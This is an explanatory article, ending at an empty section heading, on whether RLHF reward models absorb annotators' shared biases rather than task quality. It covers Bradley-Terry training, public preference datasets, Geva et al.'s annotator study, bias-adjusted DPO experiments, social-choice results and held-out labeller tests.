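# Do reward models learn the annotator's identity rather than the task?

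## What would it mean for a reward model to learn its annotator?

A reward model is a machine-learning system that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for better answers. Chatbot developers use reward models as a stand-in for human judgement because a language model in training produces far more answers than people could read. People judge a sample, and the reward model extends their judgements to the rest. Each judgement is stored as a preference label, which records which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator judged better. The annotator may be a crowd worker, a specialist or, increasingly, another language model.

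A label depends on both the answers and the person who judged them. An annotator biased toward bulleted lists will pick them more often than their quality justifies. A reward model has to learn that bias to predict this annotator's labels well, and a chatbot trained on its scores will then write lists for users who may not want them. The question is how much of what a reward model learns is the task, meaning which answer is better, and how much is the annotator.

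### How labels become scores, and scores become behaviour

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good sample answers. Second, they collect comparisons from annotators and train a reward model on them. Third, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

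Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that a dataset of comparisons contains, at a minimum, a prompt, two answers and a mark on the preferred one. This minimum does not include the annotator's name, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that rater IDs are not reliably available.

The reward model usually also starts as a pretrained language model, called its base model. Developers add a small final layer that turns the network's internal representation of the finished answer into a number. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses this design, except that the final layer outputs five numbers, each for a different quality.

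To connect scores with labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the canonical basis for a reward model. Write x for the prompt, A and B for the two answers and r for the score:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, each answer has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one answer scores higher by 1, its probability is 0.73, and if it scores higher by 2, its probability is 0.88.

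Training runs the formula backwards. For every labelled pair the loss is

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

which is small when the winner already has the higher score and large when it doesn't. If the winner leads by 2, the loss is 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The training algorithm changes the network's weights to bring down the average, and each pair pushes in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, so confident mistakes count for most. Over many similar pairs the lowest loss comes when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If annotators pick the list in 62 of 100 pairs that are alike in all other respects, the best score for a list is a lead of about 0.5.

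The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone changes no prediction. Wang and colleagues conclude that scores from such a model are comparable only among answers to the same prompt. The formula also assumes, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, that a single reward function underlies all the choices, an assumption that fails when annotators want different things.

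The probabilities also describe annotators. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that score differences predicted rates of preference very well for models trained on helpfulness comparisons. They inferred that people would prefer the resulting chatbot at a predictable rate, provided the crowd workers represent those people well. That proviso matters because a reward model that is perfect by the standard of its own loss perfectly predicts the preferences of the people who labelled its data.

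In the last stage developers train the policy to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) give the exact solution in *BA-DPO*. The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. When β is small, slight differences in score produce very large differences in behaviour.

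*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself, raising the probability of winning answers relative to losing ones. A DPO policy therefore contains an implicit reward model. Its score for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, plus a constant for each prompt.

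### What a liking for lists does to the numbers

Suppose two answers to a prompt cover the same ground. Answer A is a bulleted list, while answer B is in prose and is better by 0.5 on the score scale. An annotator indifferent to format would pick A with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.38. An annotator who adds 1.0 to anything in list form, perhaps without noticing, would score A 0.5 above B and pick it with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62, even though it is the worse answer. Ferrara and colleagues model bias this way, as a term that each annotator adds to the true reward whenever an answer has some attribute.

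A reward model that sees many such labels will learn to score A higher by 0.5. That gap accurately predicts the annotator's choices but misrepresents how good the answers are. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the estimate of 0.62 more precise. Majority voting, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as standard practice, increases the error. If three annotators with the same habit vote independently, the list wins the majority with probability 0.68.

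The result is quite different if half the annotators add 1.0 for lists and the other half subtract 1.0. The first half pick A with probability 0.62, the second half with probability 0.18, and the pooled rate is 0.40. A reward model trained on the pool gives A a deficit of 0.4, close to the true 0.5 and with the right sign. A label source is the group or system that supplied a dataset's labels. A shared bias is a liking, common to all annotators in a label source, for an attribute unrelated to the task. An individual bias is the part of one annotator's liking that differs from the source's average. Pooling labels largely cancels individual biases but does not remove the shared bias.

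Policy training then amplifies any annotator preferences that remain in the learned scores. Suppose that the starting model produces A and B equally often and that β is 0.1. With the true scores, the ideal policy favours B by e^5, or about 148 to 1. With the scores learned from the annotators who love lists, it favours A by the same ratio. Those annotators chose the worse response 62% of the time, but the resulting policy produces it more than 99% of the time. Real training runs move towards this ideal policy but stop short of it.

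Random labelling errors do much less harm than a consistent bias. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets at random, and their reward models still reached 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. Random flips move the predicted probabilities towards 0.5 but mostly leave the better answer with the higher score. An annotator's preference for lists flips labels only in favour of lists, and only on pairs where the answers differ in their use of lists, so the model learns to reward lists.

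Habits of this sort turn up in real label pools. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowd workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Zhang and colleagues looked for the reasons behind a sample of annotator disagreements. Format, such as lists versus paragraphs, played a part in 20% of the sampled disagreements from one dataset and 32% from another, and length played a part in 38% and 44%. Such differences in taste partly cancel out across annotators. But a study of disagreements can't detect a taste that all the annotators share, because a shared taste produces no disagreement.

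### Who labelled the public datasets

How much of a habit cancels depends on who did the labelling, and here the well-known public datasets have little in common.

| Dataset | Annotators | What they judged | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | US workers from MTurk, plus workers from Upwork | Which of two replies is more helpful (or, in a separate part, more harmful) | About 160,000 comparisons |
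| HelpSteer | About 200 US contractors, via Scale AI | Each answer by itself, on five scales | 37,120 answers |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 US annotators, via Scale AI | The same five scales, two answers to a prompt in sequence | 21,362 answers |
| MultiPref | About 200 workers from Prolific | Which of two answers is better, four people per pair | About 10,000 pairs |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Four answers at a time, on four scales | 255,864 answers |
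| Skywork-Reward mixture | A reward model (73%), GPT-4 (10%), people (17%) | Varies with the component dataset | 81,973 pairs |

About 20 workers produced some 80% of the data that the AI company Anthropic gathered for its HH-RLHF dataset in the first round on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep by the quality of their writing, did not filter by agreement, and largely let workers decide what "helpful" means. Workers and Anthropic's own researchers agreed on only about 63% of labels, where coin-flipping would give 50%. With so few people producing so many labels, there is a fair chance that one person's taste still affects the combined data.

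NVIDIA took more care over annotator agreement. The original *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong et al., 2023) had contractors rate each answer independently, so a preference label has to be computed by subtracting one rating from another. For HelpSteer2, the team required at least three annotators per answer, and its vendor removed people who consistently disagreed with the rest. About half of all annotations were dropped in the process, and agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This procedure reduces individual bias but not shared bias, which it could even favour, because an annotator who lacks the pool's common habit looks like an outlier.

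MultiPref is the most useful of these datasets for this question because, according to Ferrara and colleagues, it is one of the few public corpora with annotator identities. They count 227 annotators, while Zhang and colleagues count 189.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 as an LLM judge to do all the scoring. It gave GPT-4 written criteria and asked for reasons with each score, which should make the scores more consistent. But because GPT-4 supplied every label, there is no other annotator to disagree with it, and its individual biases can't be distinguished from biases that annotators share.

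In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) combined data from seven existing datasets into the Skywork-Reward mixture. ArmoRM, itself a reward model, labelled nearly three quarters of the pairs. Wang and colleagues list ArmoRM among models trained with GPT-4-generated data, so GPT-4 may have indirectly shaped these labels too. While assembling the data, the Skywork team ran into an annotator effect, that is, a part of the labels that depends on who did the labelling. ArmoRM often rated answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones. The team suspected a rating bias and manually subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores. About half of the human share comes from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, but no person compared the answers in those pairs. The team formed them by a rule that prefers refusal for harmful prompts and compliance for harmless ones.

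Newer collections mix label sources more thoroughly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with a small set of labels verified by people. Language models used these as examples to label more pairs, and automatic filters extended the result to 26 million pairs. The training objective is still plain Bradley-Terry. The paper also reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or learned from very similar data. A labelling habit in one popular source can therefore affect many reward models.

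### The 2019 study that posed the question

The question in its present form comes from work on an older kind of dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three language-understanding datasets written by crowd workers. For MNLI, workers saw a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model has to predict which. For OpenBookQA, workers wrote multiple-choice questions based on a given scientific fact. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions linking two everyday concepts. A few workers had produced most of the material, especially in the two question-answering datasets, and Geva and colleagues suspected that models were learning those workers' ways of writing. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a strong language model at the time, and ran three tests.

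To test whether knowing who the annotator is helps a model, the researchers added an annotator identifier to every example and trained again. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, but chance could easily explain that increase (p = 0.12). Where the identifier helps, it holds information about the right answer that the model had not extracted from the text, so a model trained without the identifier could lower its loss by finding that information another way.

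The recognition test checked whether a model could identify the annotator without being given the identifier. The researchers trained BERT to classify each example as written by one of the five most productive workers or by none of them. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a worker's examples that the model finds with the share of its attributions to that worker that are correct; 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, 0.8 for the worker who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and below 0.5 on MNLI.

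In the remaining test, the one that matters in practice, Geva and colleagues removed all the examples written by certain workers from the training data, tested the model on those examples, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. When they held out groups of five minor contributors to OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. The drop of at least 12 points in every group is a more reliable finding than the 23-point figure, because the group behind that figure wrote only 0.8% of the dataset, about 44 questions, and repeated runs varied by about 8 points. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. Accuracy fell for some groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI, and rose for others.

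However, accuracy may drop on a new worker's examples simply because that worker writes harder questions. To separate bias from difficulty, the researchers took single prolific workers whom they had held out and moved 10%, 20% or 30% of each worker's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size constant. Adding these examples should change accuracy little if the questions are just hard, but raise it sharply if the model lacked exposure to the worker. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all of the most productive workers. This is good evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the whole drop, but it doesn't show what the model learned from the exposure, since a few examples could reveal a worker's favorite subjects as well as their style.

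On MNLI the same control changed accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the variation there came from differences in question difficulty. Geva and colleagues point to the dataset's size, over 400,000 examples by 380 workers, against 5,457 by 84 in OpenBookQA, and to its more even division of labour. The tests disagree on MNLI. The worker's identity was informative about the answers, with the strongest statistical support of the three datasets, yet the model did about as well on unseen workers as the difficulty of their questions allowed. Geva and colleagues recommended that dataset builders use different annotators for the test and training sets.

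### Writers and choosers

The study does not apply directly to reward models. Its annotators wrote the text that the model reads, and habits in their many small choices of wording can identify them. A reward model usually reads nothing the annotator wrote, because the prompt comes from a user and the answers come from language models. The annotator only chooses between two answers, which provides at most one bit of information.

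An ordinary reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so the model cannot store individual bias in the way that BERT stored a worker's style. If one annotator loves lists, another hates them, and both judge the same sort of material, no setting of the weights can reproduce both preferences, and the model can store only their average.

Annotators sometimes write part of the text they label. The workers behind HH-RLHF wrote the human side of each conversation, and their choice of reply determined how it continued. About 20 people dominated the early collection, so a reward model could in principle recognise a worker from the prompt and adjust its scores to that worker's preferences. In UltraFeedback, the annotator, GPT-4, also wrote some of the answers. Cui and colleagues drew four models at random for each prompt from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4, so it would have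 graded its own answer for roughly one prompt in four. In a mixture such as Skywork's, the subject of the prompt indicates who or what supplied the label. The maths problems come mainly from the part that ArmoRM labelled, and the trick questions about safety come from WildGuardMix. A reward model can therefore apply one labeller's standards to maths and another's to safety, even if the text carries no trace of a person's style.

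### Three senses of "learning the annotator"

When annotators only choose between responses, the claim that a reward model has "learned its annotator" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A model recognises the annotator if it can infer from its input who supplied a label and its predictions change accordingly. Two natural tests, both used by Geva and colleagues, are to train a classifier to identify the annotator, and to give the model the annotator's identity and see whether accuracy improves. A reward model can recognise its annotator only if information about the annotator leaks into the text, as in HH-RLHF, or if the data mixes sources that cover different subjects.

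A reward model fails on other annotators when it predicts the preferences of the annotators in its training data better than those of held-out annotators, who contributed no training labels. This gap matters if the model is meant to represent the general public, but the gap alone doesn't establish its cause. If the held-out annotators prefer short answers and the training annotators preferred long ones, no single score can match both groups' preferences, even if it captures the training annotators' idea of quality perfectly. In the earlier example of a divided pool, the reward model is nearly right about the two answers but is still bad at predicting the choices of annotators who love lists.

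A reward model absorbs a shared bias when its scores include a preference common to the whole label source. The model needs no clue to anybody's identity, and it may do perfectly well on held-out annotators from the same pool, because they share the preference. This happens in the 62% case because the loss is lowest when the score fully includes the bias. The shared bias doesn't have to be a matter of taste. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could shift a whole workforce's judgements in the same direction, though they offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it and have no measurements yet.

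Detecting a bias that all the annotators share requires a comparison with something outside the annotator pool. One way is to have different annotators relabel the same pairs, so that only the annotator changes. Another is to use a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the annotators' opinions, such as whether a sum is correct. The labels alone are not enough, because they determine how annotators' biases differ but not the level common to them all, as Ferrara and colleagues prove.

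UltraFeedback shows how much these senses can differ. Its only annotator is GPT-4, so there is no second annotator to distinguish from GPT-4 or to hold out for testing. A reward model trained on it could pass every test that Geva and colleagues devised and still have fully adopted GPT-4's preferences.

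## Can preference labels separate quality from a bias that all annotators share?

Preference labels alone cannot separate quality from a bias that all annotators share. Ferrara and colleagues prove this using a simple model of biased annotators, and a single pair of answers can illustrate the proof. They also measured how much of a shared bias a language model picks up from its labels. Developers can remove much of that bias, but only if they specify in advance which attribute counts as bias.

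### A bias term for every annotator

Choose one attribute that an answer either has or lacks, such as being a bulleted list. Let δ(A) be 1 if answer A has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Each annotator k has a number θ_k, the amount that this annotator adds to the score of any answer with the attribute. The biased Bradley-Terry model is then

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = σ( [r(x, A) + θ_k δ(A)] − [r(x, B) + θ_k δ(B)] )

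A positive θ_k means annotator k likes lists, and a negative one means they dislike them. If every θ_k is zero, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When both answers are lists or both are prose, θ_k cancels and the vote depends only on quality. Only pairs with one list and one prose answer therefore give information about the annotator's bias.

The formula began as a way of ranking people and things fairly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) illustrates it with recruiters who favour men whenever they compare a man with a woman. The formula simplifies by assuming that each annotator's preference is equally strong for every prompt, so it doesn't fit somebody who wants lists for recipes and prose for condolences.

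In this example, two answers have the same content, but one is a list and the other is prose. One annotator picks the list 82% of the time and another picks it 62% of the time. All three rows below predict exactly these rates.

| True value of the list format | First annotator's bias | Second annotator's bias | Predicted votes for the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 and 0.62 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.82 and 0.62 |
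| 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.82 and 0.62 |

In the top row, the list format is worth nothing and both annotators overrate it. In the middle row, it is worth 1.0, and one annotator overrates it by as much as the other underrates it. In the bottom row, it is worth even more, and both annotators underrate it. More votes from these two people would not help to choose between the rows. The rows have only one thing in common, which is that the first annotator's bias exceeds the second's by 1.0.

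Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If a set of scores and biases fits the votes as well as possible, adding a constant c to the score of every answer with the attribute and subtracting c from every annotator's bias gives an equally good fit. The two changes cancel on mixed pairs and have no effect on other pairs, so every predicted vote stays the same. Apart from adding the same amount to the scores of both answers in a pair, which Bradley-Terry always allows, this is the only way to change the solution without worsening the fit. The votes therefore determine the difference between any two annotators' biases but not the mean bias.

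The theorem applies only when shared mixed pairs link all the annotators. If two annotators voted on the same mixed pair, their biases can be compared, because the quality of the answers is the same for both and any gap between their voting rates must come from their tastes. Annotators with no pair in common can still be linked through a chain of others. If the pool splits into groups with no such link, each group has its own free constant. This happens when a training set combines sources that labelled different pairs. Without further assumptions, nobody can then work out from the labels even how much more one source likes lists than another.

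An ordinary reward model has no information about who cast each vote, so its scores can include the pool's mean θ but not any annotator's deviation from it. That mean is the shared bias, which the labels cannot separate from quality. Annotator IDs would help predict individual votes, but they would not reveal the mean.

### Planting a bias to see where it goes

To measure how much of a shared bias gets through, Ferrara and colleagues built a dataset with a known bias. They took 7,177 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and added signatures, using first names from published lists used in earlier studies of discrimination. Each name was coded as a woman's or a man's and as black or white. Sixty simulated annotators then voted according to the biased formula, four per pair, with GPT-4's original ratings standing in for true quality. On average, the annotators added about 1.0 for a woman-coded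 name and 1.1 for a black-coded one. Some pairs showed the same answer under two different names, so quality could not affect the vote.

The experiments use DPO, which trains a policy without a separate reward model, so they show what DPO's implicit reward learns. Before DPO training, the model signed with each kind of name about half the time. The results below are for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, the smaller of the two main models.

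| Policy | Probability of a woman-coded name | Probability of a black-coded name |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| After DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| After BA-DPO, one bias term for the whole pool | 0.55 | 0.61 |

BA-DPO, short for bias-adjusted DPO, puts the term θ_k into the DPO loss and learns it along with the policy. The term changes how much weight each vote gets in training. If the policy does not yet prefer either answer in a pair and the bias is 1.0, a win for the favoured kind of name gets a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.50 in ordinary DPO, because the bias already accounts for part of the result. A win against the bias gets 0.73. After training, developers keep the policy and discard the bias terms. Across both attributes, and also with Llama 3.1 8B, the correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO had caused. A reward model that scored the answers without their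 signatures rated BA-DPO's about as highly as DPO's.

A single bias term for the whole pool worked nearly as well as a mean plus sixty personal deviations. The theory predicts this because the deviations could not have affected the policy. They did help describe the annotators, though. The estimated biases correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 for gender-coded names and 0.98 for race-coded names, and they predicted new votes as well as the true values did. A method that only rebalances groups of annotators removed 4% to 18% of the shift, because a bias that every group shares does not create an imbalance between them.

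The 81% to 95% removal deserves some caution because the simulated annotators voted by the same formula that the correction assumes, which makes the test very favourable. By the theorem, the votes fit equally well whether the shared bias ends up in the bias term or in the policy. It ended up in the bias term because that term had a much higher learning rate and took up the bias first. When the researchers trained Qwen through a small add-on to its weights and raised the policy's learning rate fourfold, removal fell from 93% to 72% for gender-coded names and from 84% to 55% for race-coded ones, although the learned bias was almost unchanged. A developer can therefore steer a shared bias out of the policy, but how much comes out depends on how the model is trained.

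### Real annotators and long answers

For a test with real people, Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, which contains 30,847 votes from crowd workers and experts, excluding ties. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer answer won 73% of the votes.

DPO lengthened Qwen's average answer by 96 tokens (words or parts of words), from 289 to 385, and Llama's by 68. BA-DPO removed 45% to 51% of the increase, and about the same share in a check on a third model, Mistral 7B. We can't tell from these data whether half is too little or too much, because longer answers are sometimes better and we don't know how many of the wins counted in the 73% the longer answer deserved.

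The researchers therefore preferred to compare how accurately the policy's implicit reward predicted new votes on pairs of unequal length and on pairs of similar length. Under DPO, accuracy was higher on the unequal pairs by 13 percentage points for Qwen and 9 for Llama, as expected if the policy had learned its annotators' preference for length. BA-DPO reduced the gap to between 0 and 5 points. This confirms that the correction worked as intended, but the original gap may not have been entirely due to bias, because a policy that rightly valued thoroughness might also predict votes better when one answer was much more thorough.

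The annotators favoured Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, about as strongly as they favoured length, but DPO barely changed how often the policy used it. Qwen's rate rose from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. The prediction gap did grow by about 7 points, so the implicit reward had learned the preference. The policy's behaviour may have changed so little partly because only 26% of votes concerned pairs that differed in formatting, compared with 59% for length. The strength of a preference in the labels is therefore not enough to predict how much behaviour will change.

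### Somebody has to choose the zero point

BA-DPO removes only the bias that its users declare, and users must be able to detect the attribute in an answer. When Ferrara and colleagues declared the gender-coded names but not the race-coded ones, the policy still signed with a black-coded name 99% of the time. The gender bias was also harder to remove, and only 28% of it disappeared, because the policy favoured names that were both black-coded and woman-coded.

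Users also have to decide what an unbiased policy would do. By default BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the starting model, so any slant from earlier training survives. The alternative is to name a target. The researchers demonstrated this on the DPO policy that signed with a woman-coded name 96% of the time. They had it answer new prompts, made copies of its answers with the names swapped, and trained it further on these pairs with a fixed offset in the loss and no new votes from annotators. Aiming for one half, they reached 0.50 for woman-coded and 0.47 for black-coded names, averaged over three runs. Targets of 0.3 and 0.7 gave 0.26 and 0.68 for woman-coded names. (They had to calibrate the offset first; the theoretical value got only as far as 0.74.)

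In the biased model, each of these rates is compatible with the original votes, as long as the estimates of the annotators' biases change to match. Ferrara and colleagues therefore chose one half based on their idea of fairness, and they call this a normative decision. The choice is easy to defend for names, but there is no obvious fair rate for length and formatting. Votes from a few annotators known to be unbiased would also determine the rate, since their θ_k would be zero, but the researchers leave that for future work.

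Some biases are easier to separate from quality because everyone agrees that the feature causing them shouldn't affect the judgment. For example, LLM judges often favour whichever answer they see first. If a judge sees each pair in only one order, its preference for an answer can't be told apart from its preference for a position. Showing both orders separates the two, as *BayesJudge* (2026) proves for a judge with no other bias. This works because the order of presentation can't make an answer better. Bullet points might, so showing annotators the same answer with and without them would isolate their effect on the votes but would not show how much of that effect was a mistake.

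### When annotators differ, their average is not what the model learns

Individual deviations cannot enter the score, but they affect the bias that does. In the simulated data, the annotators' biases towards black-coded names averaged 1.13, but a third of the annotators were biased the other way. On pairs that differed only in the name, the pooled votes corresponded to a bias of just 0.70.

Votes understate strong tastes. Annotators with biases of 2.5, 1.0 and −0.5 pick the favoured name with probability 0.92, 0.73 and 0.38. These probabilities average 0.68, which corresponds to a bias of 0.74, lower than the actual average bias of 1.0. The annotator at 2.5 already picks the favoured name almost every time, so an even stronger bias would barely change their votes.

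Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a single reward model learns from such mixtures. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the model doesn't see, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator received. They prove that, with unlimited data and a model free to give any answer any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they win, on average, against the other candidates.

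Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.00 | – | 0.20 |

B has the highest average, so it gets the highest score, even though a majority prefers A to B. If all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The model then predicts that 58% of annotators will choose B over A, but only 40% do.

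*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why training ends up there. Minimizing the loss makes each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equal its actual average. The model must therefore give B an average of 0.70 and A an average of 0.60. Each answer has only one score, so the answer with the higher average must get the higher score, even though the model then predicts the individual match-ups wrongly.

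B leads only because it always beats C. If developers draw pairs at random from a pool of answers, A comes first when C makes up less than a fifth of the pool and B comes first when C makes up more, even though no annotator's preferences have changed. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that DPO follows the same rule and that unlimited data don't remove the problem. In one of their examples, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of near-copies in a dataset can also change the scores. Part of what a reward model learns therefore comes from which answers the annotators happened to compare, rather than from the task or the annotators themselves.

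Processing the labels differently can also change the winner. If developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, the ranking follows the number of majority contests won (Copeland's rule), and A comes first because it beats both rivals. Annotators could also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. In the example, if the 60% who want A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would become 0.60 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.40 for B, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes later work on training methods that resist it.

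### What win rates leave out

A vote shows which answer somebody prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from poorer families. The information is a small nuisance to them, but it may determine whether the minority can afford college. Mentioning the grant would therefore bring more benefit on average, but the reward model learns to leave it out because most users vote for answers that omit it.

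They prove that no training method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But if hidden context only adds random noise, independent and of the same kind for every answer, Bradley-Terry training does rank answers by their average value to the annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes a similar assumption behind the usual interpretation of the Bradley-Terry formula, that annotators' biases are independent random draws from the same kind of distribution. A shared liking for lists breaks this assumption because it pushes all the annotators towards the same answers. Even when training does rank answers by their average value, that liking would count towards the average.

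*Distributional Preference Learning* reports only one experiment with real labels, in which the researchers trained reward models on the HH-RLHF dataset. When developers combine the dataset's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the model isn't given any information about which question an annotator was answering. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4% of the prompts, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25% for one trained on both. The instructions given to annotators can thus change a reward model's behaviour a great deal, even when they aren't included in the model's input.

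Siththaranjan and colleagues also built a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where the labels conflict. From this they calculated how much of the variation in scores the text could explain. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture of the two, so the method detected that a factor was missing without being told what it was. But like any study of disagreement, it cannot detect a bias that all the annotators share.

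### Replies and repeated votes

Later work has disputed how much the Borda result matters. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF respects majorities under mild assumptions. One of these, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), is that a single evaluator labels each comparison. Many datasets meet this assumption, but in MultiPref four people voted on every pair. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful to the average user as the best possible one, if the answers in the training data resemble those of the model before RLHF. If they differ, the loss in usefulness is moderate unless the difference is extreme.

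These replies make B's win over A seem less worrying in practice. They don't help with shared bias, because they rely on the preferences of the people concerned to measure success. If everyone in the pool overrates lists, a policy that fills its answers with lists counts as a success.

Another objection is that the Borda theorem assumes a model that can give every answer any score, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes, while a real reward model has to score all answers with one set of weights. Halpern and colleagues discuss a proof that, because of this restriction, a reward model that only adds up fixed features of the text can score one answer higher even when every annotator prefers the other. The proof doesn't address how often this happens in large networks.

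Better data would settle some of these uncertainties. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider a pair of answers on which anonymous votes split evenly. Half the annotators may firmly prefer each answer, each annotator may be wavering, or all of them may see a tie but have had to choose. One anonymous vote per person can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same people twice reveals a firm split, because they repeat their own choices while two different people agree only half the time. Letting annotators declare a tie separates the other two cases. The paper confirms the theory only on synthetic data. Shirali and colleagues find that linking two votes by the same annotator is enough to correct part of DPO's error.

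Assumptions can sometimes replace such data. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovers the separate preferences of two simulated annotators without any IDs, but only by assuming the correct model of how they behave.

Repeated votes don't expose a bias that everyone has, since annotators who all overrate lists will overrate them the second time too.

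## How well do reward models predict people whose labels they never saw?

A reward model can predict the preferences of new members of its labelling team almost as well as those of the members whose labels trained it. The best-known evidence comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which used RLHF with labels from about 40 contractors to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Pairs of these labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. The researchers also hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. These held-out labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the training labellers did.

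Ouyang and colleagues concluded that InstructGPT hadn't simply overfitted to its labellers' preferences. But they compared it with GPT-3, which was easy to beat because it had no training in following instructions. The largest InstructGPT model's answers beat GPT-3's 85% of the time. People with quite different tastes can agree that an answer that attempts the task is better than one that ignores it. The result also concerns the policy, not the reward model.

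The long version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* tests how well reward models predict the preferences of labellers they weren't trained on. The researchers split their labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was left out once. The reward models predicted 72.4% (± 0.4) of the preferences of labellers in their training groups and 69.6% (± 0.9) of the preferences of the group left out. Guessing would give 50%, so accuracy above chance fell from 22.4 points to 19.6 for new labellers.

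The remaining gap of 2.8 points is larger than the margins of error, even though the models weren't given the labellers' identities. With only 40 or so labellers, individual biases don't cancel completely, so the average preferences of 32 will differ a little from those of the other eight. Labellers also wrote about a fifth of the reward model's training prompts, so, as with HH-RLHF, the wording could in principle have contained clues to who was judging.

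### How accurate could the model have been?

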